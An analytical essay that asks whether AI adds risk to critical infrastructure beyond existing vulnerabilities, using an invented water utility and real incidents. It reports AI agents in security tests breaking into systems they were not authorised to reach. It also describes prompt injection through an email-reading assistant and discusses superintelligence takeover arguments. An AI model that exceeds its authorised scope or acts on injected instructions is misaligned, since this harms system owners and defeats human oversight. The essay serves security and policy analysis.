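# Does AI Add Risk Beyond What Human Attackers Can Already Do to the Same Systems?

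## The systems, the weaknesses and three ways AI can be involved

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems a society cannot go long without, such as electricity, water, hospitals and communications networks. Computers help run all of them, and human attackers have broken into those computers many times, a few times with physical effects. Security professionals disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) makes this danger worse. Some hold that an AI system can get into a power station or a water plant only through weaknesses that a human attacker could already use, so the weaknesses are the problem and AI is a distraction. Others reply that AI changes who can attack, how often and how fast, and that AI systems can now attack without being asked to.

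Both positions depend on claims about what an attacker has to get through. An invented example, a small utility that supplies drinking water to one town, makes those claims easier to follow.

### From the office to the pump

The utility's office staff send bills, answer email and keep personnel files on ordinary computers. These are information technology (IT), which handles data. A few kilometres away, a pump station lifts water to a tank on a hill. The computers there are operational technology (OT). *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

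A control loop runs the pump. A sensor measures the water level in the tank and sends the reading to a controller, a small computer at the station. Engineers set two limits, say three metres and five, and the controller switches the pump motor on when the level is below the lower limit and off when it is above the upper one. Operators in the control room watch the levels on a screen, where they can also change a limit or start the pump themselves. The software that gathers readings from scattered sites and sends commands back to them is called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition).

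Engineers often sort such a plant into numbered levels, a scheme called the Purdue Model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies, uses the same scheme. Sensors and motors are at level 0, controllers at level 1, operator screens at level 2, and site-wide systems such as the archive of past readings at level 3. The office is at levels 4 and 5. An outsider who starts from the office and wants to control the pump has to get a command down to level 1.

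Stouffer and colleagues recount that OT was once isolated from other systems and ran on special hardware with its makers' own protocols. Companies later rebuilt it from standard computers and linked it to their business networks. The invented utility has done the same. Its manager wants pumping figures in the monthly report, so a cable now runs from the control room to the office. The firm that services the pumps has a remote login so that it can check them without a two-hour drive. Each connection adds to the utility's attack surface, which NIST's *attack surface* entry defines as all the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data.

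### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw, a weak setting or a poorly guarded login that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. NIST's *vulnerability* entry also covers weak procedures and internal controls, and several of its definitions include weaknesses that can be triggered accidentally. The utility has at least three vulnerabilities. The remote-login software contains a programming error, the pump controller still has its factory password, and the accounts of two former employees still work.

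An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a vulnerability. Writing an exploit for the programming error may take an expert, while exploiting the factory password only requires typing it in. Claims that AI makes exploits easier to write therefore matter a great deal for the programming error and hardly at all for the factory password.

If the maker of the remote-login software does not yet know about the error, and so has not fixed it, the error is called a zero-day vulnerability. Once the flaw is public, it is called an "n-day", according to TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)*. The maker then normally issues a patch, which NIST describes as a "repair job" for a piece of programming.

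A patch works only once it is installed, which in the office may happen automatically overnight. Based on what Stouffer and colleagues write about OT in general, the pump station's vendor and the utility both have to test a patch first, and the utility has to plan the outage days or weeks ahead. Some OT runs on operating systems that vendors no longer patch. The equipment also stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office machines, and older devices may lack the memory for encryption or have no password protection. An attacker may therefore not need a zero-day, because a flaw that has been public for years can still be open at the pump station. Patching also doesn't replace the factory password, which someone has to change.

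### Why a break-in at the office does not move the pump

An intrusion has four stages: finding a target, getting in, moving through the network and causing the effect. Suppose an extortionist has picked the utility and tricked the bookkeeper into giving away a password. The extortionist can now read the bills, copy the personnel files and perhaps lock the office computers and demand money, but none of this stops the pump from filling the tank.

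One reason is that the office and plant networks may be separated. Stouffer and colleagues advise operators to put a buffer network between the two, so that no traffic passes directly from one to the other, and to give people different accounts on each. If the utility has done this, the bookkeeper's password won't work on the control room's systems.

A further reason is the knowledge required. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), the standard account, divides an attack on industrial equipment into two parts. In the first, the intrusion, the attacker studies the target, enters, sets up a way to send commands and collects information, much as in ordinary espionage. The second, the attack on the physical process, is a separate project. The attacker has to develop something that works on this particular installation, test it on similar or identical equipment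 (which may mean buying some), and only then deliver it. Months can pass between the two parts. At the utility, an attacker who wanted to overflow the tank would have to find out which controller runs which pump, what the operators normally see on their screens, and what protective devices will do when the level rises. A mechanical float switch, for instance, could stop the motor even if the controller commanded it to run. The crew could also go to the station and run the pump by hand.

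All this describes a well-built plant. Assante and Lee point out that an attacker can skip the entire intrusion part if the operator has connected control equipment directly to the internet. *Webs of Deception*, a research paper from the security training institute SANS, notes that many small utilities have the added problem of managing their IT and control-system teams separately, and that defenders have fewer chances to prevent an incident once the attacker is inside the control network.

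Disrupting a control system is also much easier than making the process do something chosen in advance, according to Assante and Lee's ranking. Disruption can even happen by mistake, since an intruder who searches a control network for devices may cause communication cards to fail. Operators also sometimes stop a process because they can no longer see it. Hammer's blog essay on utilities and AI describes a US gas pipeline company that did this in 2020, when ransomware encrypted its screens but not its controllers. So a break-in at the office can lead to a pump being stopped, even though it doesn't directly control the pump.

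Assante and Lee were writing about human teams, who found knowledge of the process hard to acquire. One of the main questions in the dispute is how much of that knowledge an AI system can supply.

### Tool, actor or component

A language model on its own produces text. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a command line or a browser. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, until the task is finished or something stops it. CISA's definition is broader and covers any software that can process data, make decisions and initiate autonomous actions with AI models. Under both definitions, an agent takes actions instead of only giving answers as a chatbot does.

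AI can affect the utility's safety in three ways. The most familiar is as a tool that a human attacker uses. The extortionist might have a model draft the message that fools the bookkeeper, summarise the stolen manuals and explain how the pump controller works, or might give an agent the utility's name and let it do nearly everything. The second case still counts as tool use, because a person chose the target and wanted the break-in, however much of the work the agent does.

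Opinions about this role differ more in emphasis than in content. Hammer writes that "the doors did not change; the speed of the knocking did." BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, starts from the same weaknesses but reaches a more alarmed conclusion. It says that studying the target and turning a known flaw into a working attack are the most expensive parts of an operation, and that AI could automate them. If that is right, the difficulty of these steps has been protecting the utility, and speeding them up matters a great deal. Neither text is strong evidence for how far AI has cut the cost of an attack, but together they show where the disagreement lies.

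AI can also be an actor that attacks unprompted, meaning that an agent breaks into a system that no human asked it to break into. Suppose a consultancy in another country tells its agent to compile water prices for two hundred towns. The utility's price page is down, so the agent searches the same server, finds the staff login, gets in through a former employee's account and copies the billing database, which includes the prices. The consultancy had no quarrel with the utility and may never learn what happened. An attack also counts as unprompted if someone tells an agent to attack a practice system and the agent breaks into the utility instead.

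The standard vocabulary doesn't fit this case well. NIST's definition of *threat source* covers intentional exploitation of a vulnerability and situations that trigger one by accident. The consultancy's agent falls between the two, because its steps served a goal but no person intended the break-in. An agent like this would have little reason to learn how the pump works, so it would be unlikely to cause a carefully designed overflow. But if it strayed into the control network, it could plausibly cause the accidental disruption that Assante and Lee describe, because that doesn't require knowing how the pump works.

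Lastly, the operator may itself connect AI to the plant. To save electricity, the utility buys a model that forecasts demand and recommends when to pump. It then adds a language-model assistant that reads maintenance emails and can change the limits on the controller. CISA reports that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models in the business network. The hypothetical assistant spans both, because it reads office email and can affect the pump. CISA also reports that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection.

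An outsider can now send the utility an email whose text the assistant treats as an instruction, which was impossible the year before. This attack, called prompt injection, requires neither the bookkeeper's password nor access to the control room. The AI can also go wrong without an attacker. The forecasts may become less accurate as a new housing estate changes the town's habits, or the assistant may invent a reading. Because of these risks, CISA recommends that operators send data out of the OT network to the AI system without giving that system standing access to the network, limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and keep a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

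Installing the assistant gave the utility a weakness it did not have before, prompt injection, which CISA lists as a risk specific to AI. A sceptic could say that the utility merely made an old mistake, connecting something to the plant without guarding it. That is partly true, and CISA agrees that access control, auditing and encryption still apply. But anyone arguing from the weaknesses that human attackers could already use also has to account for those that AI introduces.

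### How large the risk is, and what to do about it

Asking whether AI adds risk raises two questions. The first is how much more harm the utility should expect in a world with AI than in the same world without it. This difference is the added risk. The second is whether the utility should do anything it would not have done anyway.

IEEE, the engineers' professional association, explains in an overview of the subject that a vulnerability leads to harm only if a threat agent is capable of exploiting it and has a path to reach it. Any estimate of the risk should therefore include the number and skill of the attackers, even if the weaknesses stay the same. This is consistent with the overview's statement that the primary goal of proactive security engineering is to find and mitigate vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them.

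Suppose the pump controller with its factory password is reachable from the internet, and that the chance of someone finding and misusing it within a year is 2 per cent without AI and 20 per cent with it. In this example, whose numbers are invented, AI makes misuse ten times as likely. The remedy is still to change the password and take the controller off the internet.

The assistant that reads emails is the opposite case. Perhaps hardly anyone would bother to attack a small water utility through it, so it would add very little to the total risk. The utility would still need a new precaution, such as requiring an operator to approve every change the assistant proposes.

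The programming error in the remote-login software is harder to classify. The same patch fixes it whoever the attacker is. But if AI shortens the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first working exploit from months to hours, a patch that has to wait three weeks for a planned outage comes too late. The utility then needs another protection until the patch is installed, perhaps switching off the remote login and sending someone to the pumps instead.

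## The argument that existing vulnerabilities are the real danger

The water utility's factory password was a danger long before anyone built a language model, and changing it stops every attacker who would have typed it in, human or not. Many security professionals reason from cases like this one to critical infrastructure in general. Their reasoning, the existing-vulnerabilities argument, seldom appears in full, but it comes down to three premises:

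1. Software does damage only through systems it can reach.
2. Human attackers can already exploit those systems.
3. When humans can already cause a harm by some route, the harm does not meaningfully increase because AI takes the same route.

People conclude from these premises that AI adds no meaningful risk, and that effort should go into fixing vulnerable systems and disconnecting those that don't need to be online.

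Each premise sounds reasonable when applied to the utility. A model producing text in a distant data centre can't overflow the tank unless a command reaches the pump controller. Anyone with the password can log in to a former employee's account. And if an extortionist could have locked the office computers last year, it seems to matter little whether a person or an agent locks them this year.

If all three premises are true, AI adds no meaningful risk except through weaknesses that AI itself introduces, such as prompt injection in the utility's new assistant. Premise 2 doesn't cover those. For older systems, the argument depends mostly on premise 3, because the other two establish only that AI would use the same routes as human attackers, not how often anyone will use them.

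### Who holds the argument, and in what form

The strongest version of this argument is that AI adds no danger, a position that no prominent security expert appears to defend. *AI and Cyber*, a commentary that the British defence think tank RUSI produced soon after the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek, perhaps comes closest. It describes the threats from AI as not "nearly as powerful as the fear associated with them" and warns that exaggeration could lead to bad policy. That claim is still compatible with AI adding some danger.

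In September 2026, after agents from several AI companies had hacked their way onto the open internet, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, vice president of threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, complained that people were using cybersecurity "essentially as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he was rejecting a chain of reasoning in which AI will be able to hack everything, will therefore control everything, and will therefore kill everyone. He also considers the hacks worth taking seriously, and wants businesses and open-source maintainers to spend this time hardening their systems. His complaint can sound like the bold form of the argument, but someone could agree with him and still think a town's pumps are more likely to stop than they were two years ago.

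Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, sees "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models will copy themselves to outside computers and run there, because they need what are in effect supercomputers. Even if he is right, an agent could still connect to other systems from the machines where it already runs.

Charl van der Walt, who leads security research at Orange Cyberdefense, says in Wilson (2026), *The AI cyber threat is already here*, a Financial Times article, that AI "is not driving the security problem; it is revealing the security problems." His evidence is that cyber extortion was multiplying well before the current models, and that his team has found no extortion attack that AI ran by itself. This is a good reason to doubt that AI caused the growth in extortion over the past six years, but a weaker reason to think that AI gives attackers little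 help, since Wilson notes that some of them may have used AI tools. The evidence also has little bearing on attacks against physical equipment such as pumps and breakers, because extortion groups of this kind steal data.

AI can also drive risk by revealing vulnerabilities. A programming error does no harm to the utility's security until somebody finds it. The maker can issue a patch if AI reveals the error to them, but if a thief learns of it from AI first, AI has contributed to any resulting theft, even though the error already existed.

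A more moderate form of the argument is that AI speeds up familiar attacks but changes neither their kind nor the remedy. Ed Williams, who runs penetration testing (authorised break-ins that look for weaknesses) at the security company LevelBlue, sums it up as "speed, not novelty". His article *Why AI is accelerating old cyber risks, not creating new ones* lists weaknesses that organisations had five or ten years ago and still have: unpatched systems, weak identity controls, excessive privileges and insecure connections to suppliers. AI lets attackers find and use them faster. Williams treats even prompt injection as an old problem in a new place, since programmers have always had to check outside input. He recommends ranking the weaknesses, repairing them and reducing exposure over time.

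Williams's company sells security testing, so he has some commercial interest in this answer. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described recent attacks similarly. According to Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late*, the centre reported in November 2026 that many of the weaknesses exploited in the AI-assisted attacks it had examined were familiar, but that the attacks' speed, persistence and affordability had changed.

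This moderate form of the argument accepts that AI adds risk. Williams writes that AI has lowered the barrier to entry and lets less sophisticated attackers work with greater efficiency and success. More attackers succeeding more often means more expected harm, so he rejects premise 3 but keeps the practical conclusion about fixing and disconnecting.

A different claim is that the danger lies in people's decision to connect software to critical systems. The clearest version comes from the debate about human extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 argument by Blake Richards and co-authors that a superintelligence, an AI far more able than humans at nearly everything, could inflict physical harm only if it had access to the right infrastructure, so people could prevent the harm by withholding that access. In Johnson's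 article, Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, makes the more practical proposal that companies monitor their agents, limit their permissions and accept some loss of capability and speed in return.

This claim is useful because it draws attention to people who can reduce the danger. The utility's manager chose to let the assistant change the controller's limits, and could choose otherwise. But the cable between the control room and the office is much older than the assistant, and whether it was sensible to install depended partly on how many people were likely to try to break in through it. If AI increases that number, a connection that was an acceptable risk when the utility made it may no longer be one.

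The owner of a system isn't always the one who decides to connect an AI to it. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The owners of those systems hadn't asked an AI to run anything and had only put a computer where an agent could reach it. If that counts as a decision to connect, nearly every organisation with a website has made it.

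A Washington Post opinion piece focuses most on human decisions, blaming people even for the Hugging Face case, in which AI agents being tested broke into another company's servers. Researchers had told the models to find and exploit vulnerabilities, but had neither foreseen nor authorised the ways they did so. Yet the piece also warns, according to Enikos.gr's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek account of it, that people can now use highly capable software against each other at a speed and scale that traditional defences struggle to withstand. It is therefore possible to blame people for such attacks and still think that AI has increased the risk.

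### What "can" means

Whether human attackers can already exploit the systems in question (premise 2) depends on which attackers are meant and how much time they have.

On one reading, humans can already exploit a system if some government could do so with years of work. Wilson recalls that the US and Israel spent years preparing to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme with the Stuxnet malware, and built a physical replica of the centrifuge systems to test it on. By that standard, humans can already exploit almost anything, including a well-defended pump station. But premise 3 then becomes very hard to believe, because it would mean that the harm doesn't meaningfully increase when the ability to cause it spreads from two or three intelligence services to two thousand criminal groups.

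If "can" instead means that most criminals could do it right away, premise 3 is much easier to accept, because AI would be giving criminals an ability they already have. But premise 2 is then false for much operational technology. Wilson writes that attacks on such equipment have historically required highly specialised knowledge and months of expensive planning. This fits Assante and Lee's account, which treats the attack on the physical process as a separate project.

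So no single meaning of "can" makes premises 2 and 3 both plausible for a well-built plant. The argument seems to work because a reader may think of Stuxnet when accepting premise 2 and of an ordinary thief when accepting premise 3.

The argument is stronger for ordinary office networks. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry malware in 2017, told Wilson that most attackers won't spend time and money on a zero-day "if they can just get in for free with phishing", tricking someone into handing over a login. He makes an exception for the most capable states, which he suspects of stockpiling zero-days for later. Ordinary criminals could already phish the utility's bookkeeper before AI, so AI has less to add in the office than at the pump station. The argument is still imperfect here, because Hutchins also says that hackers mostly use AI for phishing.

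The pump station example falls within the expertise of Robert Lee, who wrote the kill-chain account with Assante and now runs Dragos, a security company that specialises in industrial systems. *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports his view that attack capabilities once reserved to intelligence services and militaries are now available to more actors, including criminal groups. This is his judgement rather than a measurement, and his company sells protection against such attacks. If he is right, more people "can" attack these systems than before, but premise 2 doesn't reflect the increase because it was already true when only a few states could.

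Some defenders might adopt an even looser meaning, under which humans can exploit any flaw they could in principle have found. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that a certain kind of attack on PHP, a programming language behind most websites, was possible, but Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that nobody had a working version until researchers used AI in 2026. Defenders could insist that a clever enough human would have been able to develop one. But then premise 2 is true of every flaw in every program, so it no longer distinguishes a dangerous system from a safe one.

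### From "possible already" to "no more likely"

Premise 3 also has a problem, because AI can make a harm more likely even if it was already possible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that twenty crews can each stop the pumps in five small towns a year, for a total of 100 attacks. If AI raises the number of capable crews to 400 and they work at the same pace, there are 2,000 attacks a year. With 50,000 such towns, each town's yearly chance of being attacked rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 25, a twentyfold increase, even though no town has a new vulnerability and the kind of attack hasn't changed.

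The example assumes that a shortage of skilled crews kept the number down. Where something else limits attackers, premise 3 may well be true. A government that could already cut off a neighbour's electricity but refrains for fear of retaliation doesn't become more willing because an AI model could save its engineers some work. Similarly, criminals who already attack every target that would pay can't attack more of them, although they might need fewer staff. Whether AI increases a familiar harm therefore depends on what has been holding attackers back, which may differ between hospitals, power grids and water plants.

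Daily Maverick's *The economics of hacking no longer favour security systems* (2026) illustrates the point with an example that is not a documented case. A building-management controller in a hospital basement still has its default administrator password and has been on the open internet for fifteen years without anyone touching it. "It is not secure," the columnist writes. "It is merely unvisited." He attributes this to a scarcity of good hackers, which he says AI agents are now ending.

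A shortage of experts can only partly explain why nobody attacked these systems, because a default password takes almost no skill to exploit. Perhaps nobody had the time to look, or nobody saw a way to make money from attacking a hospital's air conditioning. Agents can supply the time. They don't increase the payoff, but they can lower the cost of an attack enough to make a very small payoff worthwhile.

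Speed also matters, even if the number of attackers stays the same. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) argues that defenders have long assumed they have time to patch after a vulnerability becomes known, and that they can no longer assume this. The journalist Nicole Perlroth, quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'*, says "We are on attackers' clocks now", but agrees that the flaws are more than a decade old. An agent could therefore exploit a flaw like the utility's remote-login error before it was patched, when a human attacker would not have had a working exploit in time.

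It is still unclear whether attacks have become more frequent overall. In September 2026 Alexander Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. That is evidence against premise 3, but it is not conclusive, because some of those attackers may have used AI for break-ins they would have carried out anyway.

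### Reaching a system through a person

Premise 1, that software does damage only through systems it can reach, looks like the safest of the three, but "reach" has to include access through people as well as through cables and logins. Suppose an AI phones an operator in the utility's control room, imitates the manager's voice, and asks for the tank's upper limit to be raised from five metres to six. If the operator enters the new value, the AI has changed the controller's settings without connecting to any of the utility's computers.

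A defender of the argument can reply that the operator is part of the route, and that human swindlers have always made such calls. Both points are fair. The reply preserves premise 1 by counting people among the systems that software can reach. But it also weakens the practical conclusion that fixing and disconnecting systems are the only worthwhile measures, because operators can't be patched and must be reachable by telephone in an emergency. It would help to require the control room to call the manager back on a known number before changing a limit. Williams writes that AI-generated voices and faces have made such deception more convincing, and recommends training that takes them into account.

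### Two related arguments about extinction

Swoboda and colleagues have examined two arguments with much the same structure. They collected objections to the idea that AI could cause human extinction, mainly from interviews, blogs and opinion pieces, and rewrote them as numbered premises to test each one. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. Because they are writing about a future superintelligence, their verdicts can't simply be transferred to water plants, but some of the mistakes they identify appear in both debates.

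They call one of the two the Argument from Human Frailty. Frailty here means the ordinary limits of people and organisations, such as ignorance, bias, carelessness and malice. The argument runs:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce that risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
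5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios in which AI takes over.

The conclusion is that there is indeed little need to do so.

Swoboda and colleagues object mostly to the first and fifth steps. They reply to the fifth that a good reason to do one thing isn't a reason to neglect another, and that people may have to study the takeover scenarios to learn which frailties matter. They challenge the first by imagining researchers who work separately and do nothing foolish, but whose results become dangerous in combination. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is a frailty too. But if every possible failure counts as human frailty, the premise is trivially true and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their frailties well enough, given how widely leading experts disagree about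 the risk. They conclude that the argument contains an important truth, since reducing familiar human failings would reduce many serious risks from AI, but that its advocates haven't shown that little else is needed.

The existing-vulnerabilities argument is close to the argument about human frailty, with "existing vulnerability" in place of "human frailty", and it has the same triviality problem. If a vulnerability is any weakness that an attacker can use, the sceptic is right to attribute the case of the email-reading assistant to an old mistake. But on that definition, "AI does harm only through vulnerabilities" is true whatever AI can do, so it gives no reason to think that the risk has stayed the same.

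The other argument, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, is closer to the claim that the danger lies in the decision to connect. Its first premise is that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints. The second is that these include building the superintelligence at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, granting it access to weapons of mass destruction, and losing the ability to shut it down. The third is that people have an opportunity to intervene at every checkpoint they encounter. The argument concludes that people can prevent the catastrophe by deciding well. "Don't build one," which Swoboda and colleagues quote from the psychologist Steven Pinker, is the shortest version of the argument.

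They give little weight to checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. They argue that such a system wouldn't have to wait for permission. It could manipulate people, exploit zero-days in critical infrastructure and embed itself so deeply in power grids and networks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption. This argument more or less follows from the definition of a superintelligence, so a utility can learn little from it about the agents of 2026.

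Swoboda and colleagues' objection to the earlier checkpoint, not building the system, is more relevant. That checkpoint works only if people recognise that they are about to do something dangerous and then cooperate in not doing it. New abilities can appear in models without warning, and competition gives companies a motive to play down the danger. None of the leading AI companies joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument's emphasis on human choice is right, but that the argument faces serious obstacles.

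The utility faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Its manager can easily miss the chance to refuse a dangerous connection, because the firm that services the pumps may have set up the remote login years before the manager arrived. Thousands of other utilities then have to make the same choice, most of them with a supplier who finds the remote login convenient.

### Why fixing and disconnecting can still be right

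The case for fixing and disconnecting systems doesn't depend on the claim that AI adds no risk, as the factory password example showed. Someone who believes AI is making attacks much more likely has more reason to do both than someone who doesn't.

Several critics of the doomsday scenarios hold roughly this view. Lee tells Wilson that the threat falls short of what people like to imagine but is "worse than most people realise". According to Adevărul, he expects deaths from attacks on operational technology, so he clearly thinks AI adds some risk. He considers defence doable, but when asked whether the defenders will win, he says they won't. Ciaran Martin, the former head of the NCSC, dismisses the forecast that agents will take over the internet, but his worst reasonable case is still an attack with an AI component that gets out of control and causes ambulances to be turned away. Bloomberg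 Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* is more optimistic, because AI is helping defenders find flaws that have gone unnoticed for years. It also calls for faster patching, and cites a study in which companies had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting.

The stronger claim, that effort should go *only* into fixing and disconnecting systems, needs much more support. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that had proved very good at finding vulnerabilities, to gain more time to build safeguards. The restriction didn't patch or disconnect anything, but it kept a capable tool from some attackers while others worked on the flaws. Someone who thinks such restrictions are pointless has to show more than that the vulnerabilities are old. They have to show that attackers would have gained nothing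 from the model, or would soon have had another just as good.

One reason Williams gives for keeping to the basics is that boards distracted by AI will buy AI-specific products and leave their patching in disorder. That could happen, and some spending on AI products surely takes money away from making an inventory of old equipment. But he also writes that attention from boards can drive investment that was previously hard to get. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point about the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They argue that attention isn't a fixed quantity and that there is little evidence that interest in extinction has reduced interest in present harms. Reading about AI attacks might even lead a manager to ask for the first time which pump controllers are online.

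Fixing more vulnerabilities also has drawbacks. Wilson reports that organisations are now finding bugs faster than their IT systems can absorb the repairs, and that US officials blamed the rush to update software for outages in November 2026 that blocked Microsoft email in 70 countries and grounded American air traffic. The outages involved no attacker. A utility that can take its pumps offline only a few times a year has to choose which repairs to make first, so it needs some idea of which weaknesses AI has made more likely targets.

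## What human attackers have done to critical systems, and why not more

In January 2024, an attacker guessed the password to a control screen that a contractor ran in Muleshoe, Texas, and made a water storage tank overflow for 30 to 45 minutes. Hammer, who cites the US Treasury for this case, reports that the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn was responsible and that the security company Mandiant has linked the group to Sandworm, a Russian state hacking unit.

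So premise 2, that human attackers can already exploit the systems in question, is clearly true of some of them. Comparing operations that took very different amounts of work helps show how far it holds for power grids, pipelines and large plants.

| Case | Way in | Preparation | Damage | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | Malware carried into a plant that was not online | Years | Wrecked centrifuges | Its makers had built it for one installation |
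| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Phishing emails, then stolen logins | At least six months | About 230,000 customers without power for up to six hours | Crews restored power by hand |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program, then unpatched Windows computers | At least two months | More than $10 billion worldwide | Very little, inside the networks it reached |
| Colonial Pipeline, US, 2021 | Old remote-login account without a second factor | About a week | Fuel pipeline shut for days, $4.4 million ransom | The ransomware hit business systems only |
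| Aliquippa, US, 2023 | Controller on the internet with its factory password | Probably very little | A message on a screen | Operators ran the station by hand |
| Volt Typhoon, US, disclosed 2023–24 | Mostly flaws in internet-facing network equipment | At least five years | No known disruption | Apparently the attackers' own choice |
| Polish energy sector, December 2025 | Remote logins without a second factor, then factory passwords | Eleven days at one plant, perhaps nine months at another | Over 30 wind and solar farms out of contact, one turbine stopped | Security software, backups and spare capacity in the grid |
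| European refrigeration, October 2026 | Controllers on the internet with default settings or known flaws | Unknown | About 700 French sites, at least 15 fires | Alarms and staff at some sites |

### Many cheap entries

The attack in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, is typical of the low-effort cases. In November 2023 the screen of a pumping-station controller there displayed "You have been hacked," and the operators took the controller offline and ran the station by hand. Hammer reports that US agencies then counted at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make, 34 or more of them at water and wastewater systems, and blamed a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026), the attackers also got into manufacturing and transport systems. They left a message each time declaring Israeli-made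 equipment a "legal target", but disrupted very little.

Attackers had many other water systems to try. The US Environmental Protection Agency reported in May 2024 that over 70 per cent of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic federal cybersecurity requirements. Some had unchanged default passwords, a login shared by the whole staff, or former employees who still had access. The inspected systems may not be typical, and not every violation lets an outsider in. But if only one in ten of the country's about 50,000 community water systems were open to outsiders, that would still be 5,000, compared with the dozens that the agencies counted as compromised.

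The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, also got in with little effort. Sources disagree about what they hit. BlueDot writes that the ransomware attacked the company's computerised equipment and forced it to shut the line. Hammer, relying on the chief executive's testimony to the US Senate, says that it hit business systems and that the company shut the line as a precaution. The testimony is the better source, although the chief executive had an interest in how the decision looked. If he was right, the attackers stopped a major fuel pipeline without touching any of its controls. The gas company that lost its screens to ransomware in 2020 also stayed shut for about two days.

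Each of the refrigeration attacks of October 2026 also caused a fairly small loss, but there were hundreds of them in one night. Attackers changed the settings of cooling equipment across France, and temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours. The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026) puts the losses of one chain, Intermarché, at tens of millions of euros in a single day. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) reports that the victims also included butchers, a slaughterhouse and food-processing plants. If the total loss was, for illustration, €35 million, each of the 700 sites lost €50,000 on average. A loss of that size is serious for a butcher. The total would be minor for France, but far larger than the losses from any earlier intrusion of the same kind.

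Investigators differ somewhat on how the attackers did it. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) blames default passwords and configurations, and calls the method "trivial", within reach of anyone who found the controllers. Help Net Security's *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (2026) points to flaws in the controllers' management pages, and quotes the researcher Kevin Beaumont as saying that many of the units are so old that no patch exists. Researchers at the security company Claroty had published flaws in two makers' controllers in early August, and both makers released fixes. But Help Net Security's report on the first day of the attacks, *Cyberattacks hit European grocers* (2026), found no confirmed link between those flaws and the attack.

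Exposure to the internet seems to have determined which shops were hit in the second wave, three weeks later, which strongly supports the view that exposed systems are the problem. Khaleej Times' *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe forcing food disposal* (2026) reports that a Belgian refrigeration company had secured about 90 per cent of its installations after the French attack, and that some of the remaining 10 per cent were in the shops hit. TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators* reports that all 23 affected stores of the Swedish chain ICA had connected their equipment outside the chain's central network.

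This example would be less useful to them if AI had carried out the attacks, but nobody appears to have confirmed that it did. In mid-October, Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* found no confirmed evidence of AI involvement, and the explanation DomainTools Investigations gave a month later doesn't require AI. The attackers' identity isn't entirely settled either. France blames Shahid Kaveh, the Revolutionary Guard unit behind the American water-controller attacks, citing its digital infrastructure, similarities to other intrusions and traces of Farsi. Iran denies it. Two pro-Russian groups have claimed the attacks without proof, and Romania's cybersecurity director doesn't suspect a state.

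### A few costly operations

At the other extreme, Stuxnet's makers wanted to damage centrifuges without alarming the people who watched them, and they had a replica to test it on. The plant had no internet connection, so they are generally thought to have got Stuxnet inside on removable drives. It later spread to a great many other computers but did little there, because it was written for one particular installation. Such work is very expensive, and most of it is useless against the next target.

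In December 2015, attackers blacked out part of Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. BlueDot says in one place that they had prepared inside the network for more than six months, and in another that the Russians had been inside the grid for a year and a half. Even six months is a long time to prepare for an outage of at most six hours, but the attackers may have cared more about frightening people or testing a method than about keeping the power off.

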